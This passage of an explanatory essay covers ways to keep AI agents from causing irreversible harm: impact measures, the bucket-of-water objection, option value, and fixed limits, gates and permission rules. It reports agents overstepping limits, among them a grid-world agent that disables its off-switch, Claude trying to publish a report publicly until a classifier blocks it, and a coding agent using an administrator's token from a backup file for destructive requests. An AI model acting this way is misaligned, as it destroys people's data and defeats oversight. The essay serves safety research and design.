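| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |
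| Average of all 12 | 0.78 → 1.18 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 25% |

The average safety score rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Merely offering the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that models have a "compulsion to act" and need explicit instructions to overcome it.

The average loss of helpfulness understates the loss among the models that actually quit. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. The six open models quit much less often, and their helpfulness rose slightly, which brought the average loss close to zero.

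The study also couldn't have found a large drop in helpfulness, because most models scored about 1 or lower before they were told to quit. A score of 1 means that the agent had only a small chance of doing what the user wanted. All the scenarios came from a benchmark designed to expose risky behaviour, so the results don't show how often the same instructions would interrupt ordinary work. For a company whose agent makes 1,000 mostly harmless deletions a day, those interruptions would be the most important drawback.

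The safety score is also a poor guide to extreme effects. An agent that does nothing scores 3. Any outcome that is likely and severe scores 0, and a loss of just over $1,000 can count as severe, so it can score the same as the end of the company. One of the tested models, Qwen 3 32B, also simulated the tools and graded every run. The study is good evidence that clear instructions make some models stop when a request is visibly ambiguous, but only indirect evidence about a deletion that looks routine.

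### The price of caution

Every deletion is new in some respect, such as the file's name, its date or the project it belongs to. If the storage agent describes each deletion by 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations, and the 2,000 verdicts cover at most 0.2% of them. An agent that treated all the rest as forbidden could do very little of its job. If it asked about each one, the reviewers might soon stop reading its requests.

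Ten features give only 1,024 combinations, so the verdicts could in principle cover them all, and the agent would rarely have to ask. But if the existence of a backup isn't one of the ten features, deleting the last copy of a file looks exactly like a deletion reviewers have approved many times. Using fewer features makes the agent more useful, but it can also remove the warning the company most needs.

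The company needs the agent to be cautious about new kinds of loss, above all irreversible ones, but not about new file names. The agent could ignore most other novelty if it could reliably recognise an irreversible effect before causing one.

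## Can irreversibility be measured without knowing what people value?

The storage agent can't learn to recognise irreversible effects from the 2,000 verdicts, because every deletion the reviewers judged had a backup. Several researchers have tried to define irreversibility in general terms, so that an agent could work out from its model of the world how much an action would destroy. Such a measure is value-agnostic if it uses no information about what people care about.

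Alexander Turner, one of the researchers behind attainable utility preservation, has given two reasons for wanting such a measure. First, people need a safeguard most when an agent has learned the wrong values, and a safeguard that depends on the same learned values will fail in the same cases. In the earlier formula for an ensemble's scores, the agent and the safeguard would share the error c, so neither could be used to catch the other's mistake. Second, a measure that could reliably tell good effects from bad ones would have to contain most of what people want. Anyone who could build it would have solved the larger problem and would hardly need the safeguard.

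Turner made these arguments in a list of requirements for grading impact measures, an approach to grading he no longer endorses. But the point about shared errors doesn't depend on the list, and it applies directly to any safeguard that the company fits to its verdicts.

### Counting the states an agent can still reach

The simplest rule that ignores what people value penalises an agent for making its starting state unreachable, and it gives every irreversible act the same penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has broken an egg for an omelette and therefore has no further reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, calls this the "what the hell effect".

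Relative reachability avoids it by considering every state the agent might want to reach:

d = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(baseline; x) − R(current; x), 0)

Here x runs over all |S| states, and R(a; b) measures how easily the agent can get from a to b. If the shortest route takes N steps, R is γᴺ, where γ is slightly below 1 so that distant states count for less. If there is no route, R is zero. When γ is 1, R is 1 for any state the agent can eventually reach. The formula replaces negative differences with zero, so only losses count.

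A robot is in a room of six squares, arranged in two rows of three. It starts at the top left, its goal is at the top right, and a vase stands between them. The vase breaks if the robot steps onto its square. The robot can be on any of the other five squares while the vase is intact, and on any of the six once it is broken. This makes 11 possible states, all reachable at the start. If the robot breaks the vase, it loses access to five of them, so with γ at 1 the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. If it goes through the bottom row instead, it can still reach all 11 states and the penalty is zero. Neither calculation uses any information about the vase's value.

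In the original paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested this measure in small grid worlds with each of the three baselines described earlier. When a box blocked the way, agents with relative reachability took a longer route that left the box recoverable, while agents penalised only for losing the baseline state pushed it into a corner. The results still depended partly on human values, because for each penalty the researchers tried eight settings of the weight λ and kept the one that did best on a hidden score representing what the designer wanted.

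### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their measure, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it never has to carry out. Before each action, it checks how much the action would change its ability to pursue them:

penalty = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(nothing)

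Qᵢ(action) is the most reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took the action now and then did its best to achieve that goal. Qᵢ(nothing) is the same quantity if it did nothing at this step. The division keeps the result from depending on the units used for the rewards.

In the room with the vase, suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each worth 1: to stand on the goal square with the vase intact, to stand on the goal square whether or not the vase is intact, and to stand on the vase's square. At first the robot can achieve any of them. Breaking the vase makes the first goal impossible but not the other two, so the penalty is 1/3. With the paper's default λ of 0.67, this subtracts 0.22 from a task reward of 1. The detour takes two extra steps, which reduces the reward by less than 0.01 at the paper's discount rate, so the robot goes around the vase.

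The formula also penalises gains in ability, which matters when the agent faces being switched off. An agent that is off can't pursue any goal, so disabling its off-switch greatly increases what it can achieve. In one of the paper's five grid worlds, the agent would shut down within two steps unless it disabled the switch. It left the switch alone when penalised for both gains and losses, but disabled it when penalised only for losses.

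An agent using attainable utility preservation and a perfect model of its surroundings got the best possible result in all five worlds, while one using relative reachability did so in three. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of baseline and the penalty on gains, and expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same choices.

The auxiliary goals were random, each assigning every state an arbitrary reward between 0 and 1. Even so, five of them were enough to prevent the side effect in one world. The researchers' explanation is that an agent able to pursue one goal tends to be able to pursue others. Spilt paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and the designer's actual goal may well be one of them.

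*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then moved to much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. On four tasks, an agent that preserved its ability to pursue a single random goal avoided many side effects with only a modest loss of performance. These worlds are still simulated grids, so the results are indirect evidence about agents that work on real computer systems.

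The measure can also penalise things nobody minds. In the 2019 experiments, agents with λ above 1 never finished their task, because finishing ended the episode and left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal. The formula therefore counted finishing as the greatest possible loss.

Overman and Bayati further object that the agent has to calculate the best it could do for every auxiliary goal, that there is no principled way to set λ, and that the method gives no guarantee about how often harm will occur. Their own method, described earlier, replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers. This makes it practical for language models but no longer value-agnostic, and overseers trained on the company's verdicts could repeat the errors of the learned tolerance.

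### How much worse is it to lose everything?

Both measures increase with the amount of damage, but how quickly depends on how someone has described the world. Suppose a company has 20 files without copies, and each file either exists or is gone for good. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible states, and every lost file halves the number the agent can still reach. The table shows the penalty before multiplying by λ. It ignores discounting and assumes that the value of a random goal is the reward of the best state the agent can still reach.

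| Files lost | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, many random goals | Attainable utility, one goal per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 19 | 0.999998 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.999999 | 0.5 | 1 |

Under relative reachability, losing all 20 files is only twice as bad as losing one. If the files are the same size and the agent's reward is the space it frees, deleting them all brings 20 times the reward for twice the penalty. An agent with a reason to delete one worthless file would therefore have a reason to delete all 20. The capped deviation measures had nearly the same defect.

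Random goals have the opposite problem. With a million states to choose from, there is nearly always another that is almost as good, so the first ten losses add almost nothing to the penalty. With one goal per file, the penalty is proportional to the number of files lost, which again implies that the last file matters exactly as much as the first.

The agent could study the storage system for years without learning which column is right, because all the columns are based on the same facts about the files. They differ only in which distinctions between outcomes count.

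### The bucket of water

In *Reversible changes*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) turned this difficulty into a general objection. A robot has to cross a shallow pool with a bucket of water at its edge. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. On the fastest route, the robot goes straight through the pool and kicks the bucket into it. Armstrong asks whether this is reversible.

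If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If they need the exact balance of salts, perhaps for an industrial process, restoring it would take a lot of work. If they care about the exact molecules, because this was the last bathwater of someone's late husband, nobody can get them back. The robot's action and its physical consequences are the same in all three cases.

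Armstrong also argues that the robot can't always leave the bucket alone to be safe. Almost every action closes off some possibility forever, so a robot that refuses any act that could be a great and permanent loss according to some conceivable goal can't do anything. It has to kick the bucket when the contents don't matter and there is something to gain, and both conditions depend on what people value.

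The storage agent faces the same question even when it has a backup. Restoring a file may bring back its contents but give it a new creation date. Most companies would consider the file restored, but one that needs the original date as evidence in court would not.

Lindner and colleagues describe an industrial version in which an AI system runs a chemical plant and its penalty depends on the mass of waste. If it can choose between a reaction that releases a lot of oxygen and one that releases a small amount of poison, it has a reason to choose the poison. Adjusting the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help, because a high λ shuts the plant down and a low one still leaves the risk of toxic waste. The same penalty would discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

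### Replies to the bucket

Krakovna replied in the comments that a designer has two ways to make the distinction, one of which is the weight λ. If the robot has to put out a fire on the other side of the pool, the designer can set λ low enough that the robot will kick the bucket into the pool. Armstrong agreed that λ can express how much the bucket matters compared with the task. But a single λ can't distinguish between two buckets on the same route, so a robot with a low λ would kick a bucket of bathwater into the pool as readily as a bucket of tap water.

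Krakovna also suggested giving some states or auxiliary goals more weight than others. The weights would contain information about people, which an agent could partly infer from how they keep their surroundings, as in the work by Shah and colleagues discussed earlier. She didn't think an impact measure had to be value-agnostic, provided it needed less information about preferences than learning people's values in full. Armstrong wrote that, in that case, they fully agreed. He thinks methods of this kind need some human preferences but not all, because people with very different values can still agree on what counts as a low impact.

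Turner objected to the framing. He thought the aim was to stop an agent from taking away people's power to get what they want, including their ability to redirect the agent, and that this doesn't require tracking molecules. He argued that kicking the bucket would change how attainable most goals are, so the robot would walk round it, and he saw no real risk in that. Armstrong answered that in other situations the robot must kick the equivalent of the bucket. Turner agreed that Krakovna's summary of the objection was cogent, but he thought the deeper disagreement was about what people need an impact measure to do.

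A further comment, by Michael Cohen, suggests a partial measure that doesn't depend on human preferences. If the water is spilled, most goals that use it would lose roughly what it costs to replace. Attainable utility preservation might therefore penalize spilling an expensive salt mixture more than spilling tap water, although Cohen was very unsure that it works as intuition suggests. This would handle the industrial bucket but wouldn't protect the bathwater, because the exact molecules in every bucket are equally impossible to replace.

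### Does the objection apply to catastrophes?

Armstrong's argument is correct about the bathwater. No measure that ignores what people value can distinguish it from any other water. The argument is much weaker for catastrophes, because a catastrophe interferes with nearly everything anyone might want to do. A company that has lost all its files can't pay its staff or serve its customers. If the auxiliary goals included these tasks, the penalty would be large even though nobody had ranked the goals.

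A measure based on goals can also detect disasters that a count of deleted files would not. Suppose the two million files are encrypted, and the agent deletes the only copy of the key, a one-kilobyte file. Only one file is gone, but every goal that depends on the encrypted files is now out of reach, so the penalty is as large as if the agent had deleted them all.

Some severe losses still look small. The only recording of an earthquake is one unopened file, and hardly any of the company's goals would depend on it. It matters because of what seismologists value, so an agent that doesn't know this has no reason to treat it differently from an unopened log file. Some enormous changes, though, are welcome. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, points out that a cure for cancer would raise the world's population and cut hospital incomes. It concludes that it is difficult,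 but might be possible, to separate such consequences from harmful ones with a generic measure.

Attainable utility preservation also uses what the agent can still do as a stand-in for what people can do, and the two can differ. If the agent encrypts the company's files and keeps the key, it can decrypt them at any time, so its own abilities hardly change, but the company may have effectively lost its files.

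These cases count against a purely value-agnostic limit, but the company only needs a limit whose errors differ from those of the learned tolerance. That limit can include human values as long as they don't come from the 2,000 verdicts. Without looking at the verdicts, a manager could list a dozen things that the company must always be able to do. The list would probably have gaps, and the earthquake recording could be missing from both the list and the verdicts. But the list would at least give an agent a reason not to delete two million files and their backups, and the verdicts never gave it one.

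### When the baseline rewards undoing good work

A sensible list of goals can still produce bad behaviour if the agent compares its actions with the wrong baseline. With the inaction baseline, a storage agent that restores 500 files after a disk failure has the same reason to delete them again as the robot had to put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Arbital gives the example of an agent that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it was.

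The stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, removes this incentive, but it also removes the incentive to clean up. Suppose the agent has to pause the nightly backups while it works. It is penalized as soon as it pauses them, because its model predicts that files will go unprotected if it then does nothing. From the next step on, the do-nothing baseline already includes unprotected files, so the agent gets no credit for turning the backups on again, and doing so takes an extra step.

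In their later paper, Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the agent's actions with a world in which it did nothing from the start. To stop the agent undoing its own task, the designer would then reward it for every state in which the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent undoing might also outweigh harm that occurs after the task is complete. The agent would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it would keep earning rewards. They regard the problem as unsolved.

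Baselines also fail when several agents do the same job. Suppose the company runs two copies of the storage agent, and each takes over if the other stops. If the first copy did nothing, the second would delete the files, so the first copy's deletion makes no difference compared with its baseline. The same is true of the second copy, so both receive a penalty of about zero for destroying two million files. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing this problem.

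### What the agent has to know

Even with the right goals and baseline, an agent must predict whether it can undo an action it has never taken. In the experiments, the agents mostly learned this by trying. Those in the original reachability study explored for 9,000 episodes, gradually acting less at random. They could learn that a corner traps the box by pushing it there, and the simulator then restored the room. An agent that deletes the last copies of a company's data can't restore them and try again.

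Agents in the reachability study assumed by default that they couldn't get from one state to another until they had found a route, so they treated entering an unfamiliar state as irreversible. This default is useful because it makes an agent cautious about novel outcomes, but it works only if the agent predicts that the outcome will be novel. If the backup catalogue wrongly lists a remote copy of every file, the agent will expect to be able to reverse the deletion. The learned tolerance relies on the same catalogue, so it would be wrong for the same reason. A limit that is independent of the learner's errors about values can therefore still be affected by its errors about facts.

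An impact measure can also fail when the agent's model of the world improves. Arbital describes an agent whose penalty depends on how many things it affects. While its model is crude, most actions seem to affect only a few things, and the agent behaves carefully in every test. A more capable version may realise that everything it does slightly influences almost everything else. All its actions then receive the maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer affects which one it chooses. The earlier tests would not reveal this failure, just as tests can miss failures in a learned tolerance.

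An imperfect measure could be used to choose which effects people review. Arbital suggests sorting the effects of a plan by size and showing the largest to the operators, and Lindner and colleagues similarly propose asking for feedback when the penalty is high. People would then supply the values, and the measure would only have to put the effects in roughly the right order, which is a much easier requirement. In the example with 20 files, the three measures gave sizes for a loss that differed by factors of up to 500,000, but they all ranked the losses in the same order.

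## How well do fixed limits work, and what do they cost?

A fixed limit decides in advance what the agent should do about the largest effects, for example by forbidding them or requiring a person's approval. Ranking effects by size leaves that question open. But permanent losses may not need a separate rule, because an agent that weighs harms against benefits could count them as large harms.

### What waiting is worth

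Economists met this question when they studied whether to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry in the same year, showed that the ordinary calculation leaves out the benefit of putting off an irreversible choice while learning more. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that could become farmland. A government can clear the forest later but can't undo the clearing, so if it will know more next year about what the forest is worth, keeping it for now has an extra benefit.

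Suppose an irreversible act gains 10 with a probability of 90% and loses 60 with a probability of 10%. Acting now is worth, on average,

0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 60 = 3

so an ordinary calculation recommends it. Now suppose that waiting costs 1 and reveals which outcome would occur. The decision maker then acts only in the good case, and waiting is worth 0.9 · 10 − 1 = 8. If waiting reveals nothing, the decision maker faces the same gamble later and has paid 1 for the delay, so waiting is worth only 2.

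Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, define the quasi-option value as the difference between waiting with the information and waiting without it, which here is 8 − 2 = 6. That is the 10% chance of avoiding a loss of 60. (The OECD chapter subtracts the best immediate choice instead, which gives 5.)

With the same numbers, acting at once is better than waiting if the delay costs more than 6, or if it has less than a one in six chance of revealing the outcome. With the original cost of 1, acting at once is also better if the chance of the bad outcome is below one in 60. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's remark that an irreversible action may still be worth taking, because irreversibility only reduces the benefits that people weigh against the costs.

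Sometimes people can learn only by acting. An oil company doesn't know how much oil lies off a coast until it drills exploratory wells, and Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some drilling. They think environmental questions are usually different, since biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone clearing it.

For the storage agent, waiting is usually cheap. Suppose keeping the two million files for another month costs $100, and deleting them would cost the company $5 million if it needed them. If the company will know by the end of the month whether it needs them, waiting is worth the $100 whenever the chance that it does is above one in 50,000. Hiding the files from employees during that month would help the company find out, since anyone who needs one will probably complain. But nobody will look for the earthquake recording that month, so the company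 would learn nothing about it by waiting.

The correction doesn't replace a good estimate of the loss. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), in which quasi-option value justified keeping more forest but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary values right. For the storage agent, the ordinary value is how much harm losing the files would do, which the 2,000 verdicts don't measure.

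An agent that knows people's goals can change may not learn to avoid irreversible actions on its own. *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal* (Mayer, 2024), an MIT thesis, tested this in small games where a robot helps a person whose goal changes from time to time, and where the robot's irreversible actions permanently close off moves. The robot rarely took such actions when the simulated person always chose well, but when the person chose at random or only approximately well, it took more of them the more often the goal changed. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument for keeping options open. The games had only two or four positions, so they are weak evidence about real agents, but they do give a reason not to assume that agents will become cautious by themselves.

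### Forms of limit

The company could impose a limit on the storage agent in several ways.

| Form | Example | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | The agent may never delete the payroll folder | Someone thinking of the danger beforehand |
| Cap on magnitude | The agent may delete at most 1,000 files per command | Counting the quantity that matters |
| Compulsory sign-off | A person must approve any deletion without a backup | That person reading the request |
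| Undoable actions | Deleted files stay in a hidden folder for 30 days | Someone missing them within 30 days |

The great advantage of making actions undoable is that it doesn't block any of them. *Parallax* (2026) proposes that before any destructive action, an agent's software should save enough of the current state to restore it, much as databases keep a log. This also limits the damage from actions that every other check misses. But the software can restore only what it controls. It can't recall an email from someone else's inbox, so the proposal requires human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems.

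*Can You Undo It?* (2026) presents a working gate that sorts an agent's possible tool calls into five classes by how far someone could recover from them. By default, it asks a person before any call in the three least recoverable classes. Actions that look alike can fall into different classes. For example, deleting a public message removes the text, but its readers still know what it contained. The gate doesn't check that recovery is possible. Whoever installs the agent has to supply the backups, the recovery commands and the protection for later changes by other people. If those are missing, the gate will treat a permanent deletion as recoverable.

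A delay can also last until the agent has learned what it needs to know, as in the worked example, instead of for a fixed time. In *MemTX* (2026), a system for agents with long-term memory, a customer's refund stays blocked until the agent has either confirmed or dropped its belief that the customer is eligible. Such arrangements still seem to be uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that reversing the consequences of a bad record was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that undoing effects outside the system was rarer still.

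### Hard denies in Claude Code

Claude Code has two versions of a forbidden-actions list. A user can write a deny rule, which the program applies before the permission classifier evaluates the command. Anthropic has also added "hard denies", kinds of action that it designed the classifier never to approve, even when a user requests them. The main example is sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, a user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can also add their own rules.

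A deny rule is a fully fixed limit, but a hard deny depends on the classifier, a language model that must identify that a command would send secrets outside before it can refuse. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier stopped it. The company doesn't give an error rate for hard denies alone. The closest figure is for the classifier as a whole. In tests with synthetic attacks, some of them attempts to steal data, it still missed 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it.

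### Written instructions against an enforced gate

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a page of written rules with a gate that contains no model. Three coding agents worked on small invented projects, each with something forbidden within reach. In the destructive tasks, the agent's access token had expired or belonged to the wrong environment. A more powerful token lay in a file that the task didn't require, and the documentation presented a destructive administrative request as an incident procedure. The gate held a table of forbidden requests, blocked any that matched and logged the attempt. Every target was a mock service.

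| Condition in the destructive tasks | Gate | Runs with the destructive request |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | On | 0 of 15 |
| Written rules | On | 1 of 15 |
| Neutral text of similar length | Off | 3 of 15 |

No run destroyed any data. In the run with written rules, the agent sent seven requests, and the gate blocked them all. The agent tried different methods and at one point used an administrator's token from a backup file. In the three runs without a gate, the mock service rejected the requests. Across all the tasks with a gate, agents attempted something forbidden in 5 of 90 runs, and the gate blocked every attempt. All five runs used the same agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model.

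These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions, since zero attempts in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 22%. Dhuri had planned to run the first two conditions without the gate, but a script error kept it on, so the study can't show how far written rules alone reduce forbidden requests. OpenCode's destructive runs hint that the rules have some effect. It used a token it had found in the project in all five runs without instructions, while no such token reached the service in the five runs with written rules, although the gate blocked one attempt.

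The gate's perfect record is also less impressive because Dhuri wrote the table for each task knowing exactly which request was dangerous. He notes that the gate does not address "boundaries a team cannot list in advance". The study is therefore good evidence that a gate enforces a list reliably, but it doesn't show whether a company's list would be complete.

### Rules that users write themselves

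A company might let users set an agent's limits. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

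One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, 40%, compared with 60% for those who approved every action and 54% for those who had the model's help. After adjustment, the gap between the first and third groups was 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the second and third was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups felt about equally in control.

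Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask" instead of setting a limit, and they usually said yes when asked. Of the 29 people who had chosen to decide on deletions case by case, 17 (59%) approved the permanent deletion, compared with about 35% in each of the other groups. They may have approved it more often because they felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger, but participants weren't asked for their reasons.

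The 16 "never" rules did work as limits, but some also blocked necessary actions. Ten of them covered private information, which no necessary action involved, so they blocked 20 cases of overreach without interfering with the tasks. The other six covered categories that included both unwanted and necessary actions, and they blocked 11 cases of overreach and 11 necessary actions.

The day was simulated, the session took about 11 minutes, and nobody could lose real money or files. Yan also recruited more people for the rule-writing group only, after random assignment had ended. The result was similar in the original sample, but that sample had only 16 rule-writers. The four broad categories may also have pushed people towards "ask". More specific rules, such as one for files older than five years, might have produced more firm decisions.

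### Incomplete lists and small steps

Some limits that people want don't fit into a simple list. For *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) collected 481 public instruction files that developers had written for Claude Code. A language model identified 870 security rules in them, and two security practitioners checked a sample. Only 4.4% of the rules had a built-in control that could enforce the whole rule without also blocking many safe actions. Under looser matching standards, the share was 14% to 17%.

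Rules that the built-in controls can't enforce often depend on a condition. One developer wanted the agent to publish a software package only when making a release. A deny rule can block the publishing command, but it can't check whether there is a release. A ban on deleting last copies has the same problem, because the built-in controls check commands and file paths, not what is on the backup server. The company would have to write code to check that. Many teams may write such code, and Yan didn't count it, so the figures don't show how many rules go unenforced.

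A rule that checks for backups can still leave a loophole. The agent might change how long the backup service keeps files from 30 days to zero, which would make the service delete the backups itself. The agent might also delete the one-kilobyte encryption key described in the previous section, which a limit on the number of files deleted would not prevent.

Small deletions add up, so a cap on each command also needs a cap on the running total, though even that may not be enough. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 routine deletions a day, averaging 100 files each. A daily cap must then allow at least 100,000 files, and the agent could delete two million files in 20 days without exceeding it. A cap on deleting last copies can be much tighter, because routine work deletes none of them. Caps therefore work best on quantities that stay near zero in ordinary use. The running total must also be stored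 outside the agent, so that a restart doesn't reset it, and must cover all agents that share the storage.

### Emergencies and habitual sign-off

Sometimes the delay itself causes permanent damage. Suppose malware is destroying 10,000 of the company's files a minute at 3 a.m., and the agent can stop it by wiping an infected server that holds the only copies of 5,000 files. If the rule makes the agent wait 20 minutes while a manager is woken, the company loses 200,000 files to protect 5,000. The OECD chapter describes the same conflict in climate policy, where waiting avoids sunk costs but allows irreversible warming. More generally, MichaelA (2023) points out in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* that a delayed action may gradually lose value or miss its only opportunity.

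The company could exempt emergencies, but then the agent has to judge what an emergency is. In Dhuri's tests, OpenCode tried to use the incident procedure for an ordinary job. A safer exemption would cover only reversible measures. Disconnecting the infected server from the network might stop the malware as quickly as wiping the server, and the 5,000 files would survive. Where no reversible measure exists, keeping to a strict limit will sometimes cause a larger loss than breaking it.

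Compulsory sign-off avoids some of this rigidity, but it becomes less effective with use. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule by June 2026 that let some commands run without approval. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. Auto mode now ignores the broadest ones, which amounts to a fixed limit on the exceptions users can make.

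Requiring sign-off only for deleting the last copy of something would produce far fewer requests than requiring it for every deletion. None of these studies tested whether people read requests more carefully when they are rare.

### The dispute over rigid rules

Supporters of fixed limits argue that success on routine tasks doesn't test a learned tolerance in the cases the limits cover. A ban on deleting last copies doesn't depend on w₂, the penalty that the routine verdicts couldn't determine. An engineer can check the ban by trying to delete a test file that has no backup, but nobody can inspect a learned tolerance for every case it might get wrong. Dhuri advises teams to tell agents what they want in writing and to enforce boundaries in "a layer the model cannot argue with".

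Critics can reply that whoever wrote the rule also had limited experience. A team that has lost a database will forbid deleting databases, but it may not think to protect encryption keys until it loses one. A model that has learned to judge side effects can at least respond to a danger that nobody listed. It can also recognise exceptions, while a fixed rule gives the same wrong result every time until someone rewrites it.

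The point about past experience applies more to lists of actions than to rules about a property. A ban on deleting last copies would protect the earthquake recording even if the rule's author had never heard of the file. But such rules also forbid more things that people need. If a customer uses a legal right to have personal data erased, the company must delete every copy, and the ban would stop the agent from deleting the last one.

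The company could send those requests to a person. If there are only two a week, that person has time to check which files the agent proposes to delete and whether they all belong to the customer. The company would probably have to automate the check if there were 200 a day, and decide again which of those decisions it trusts a model to make.
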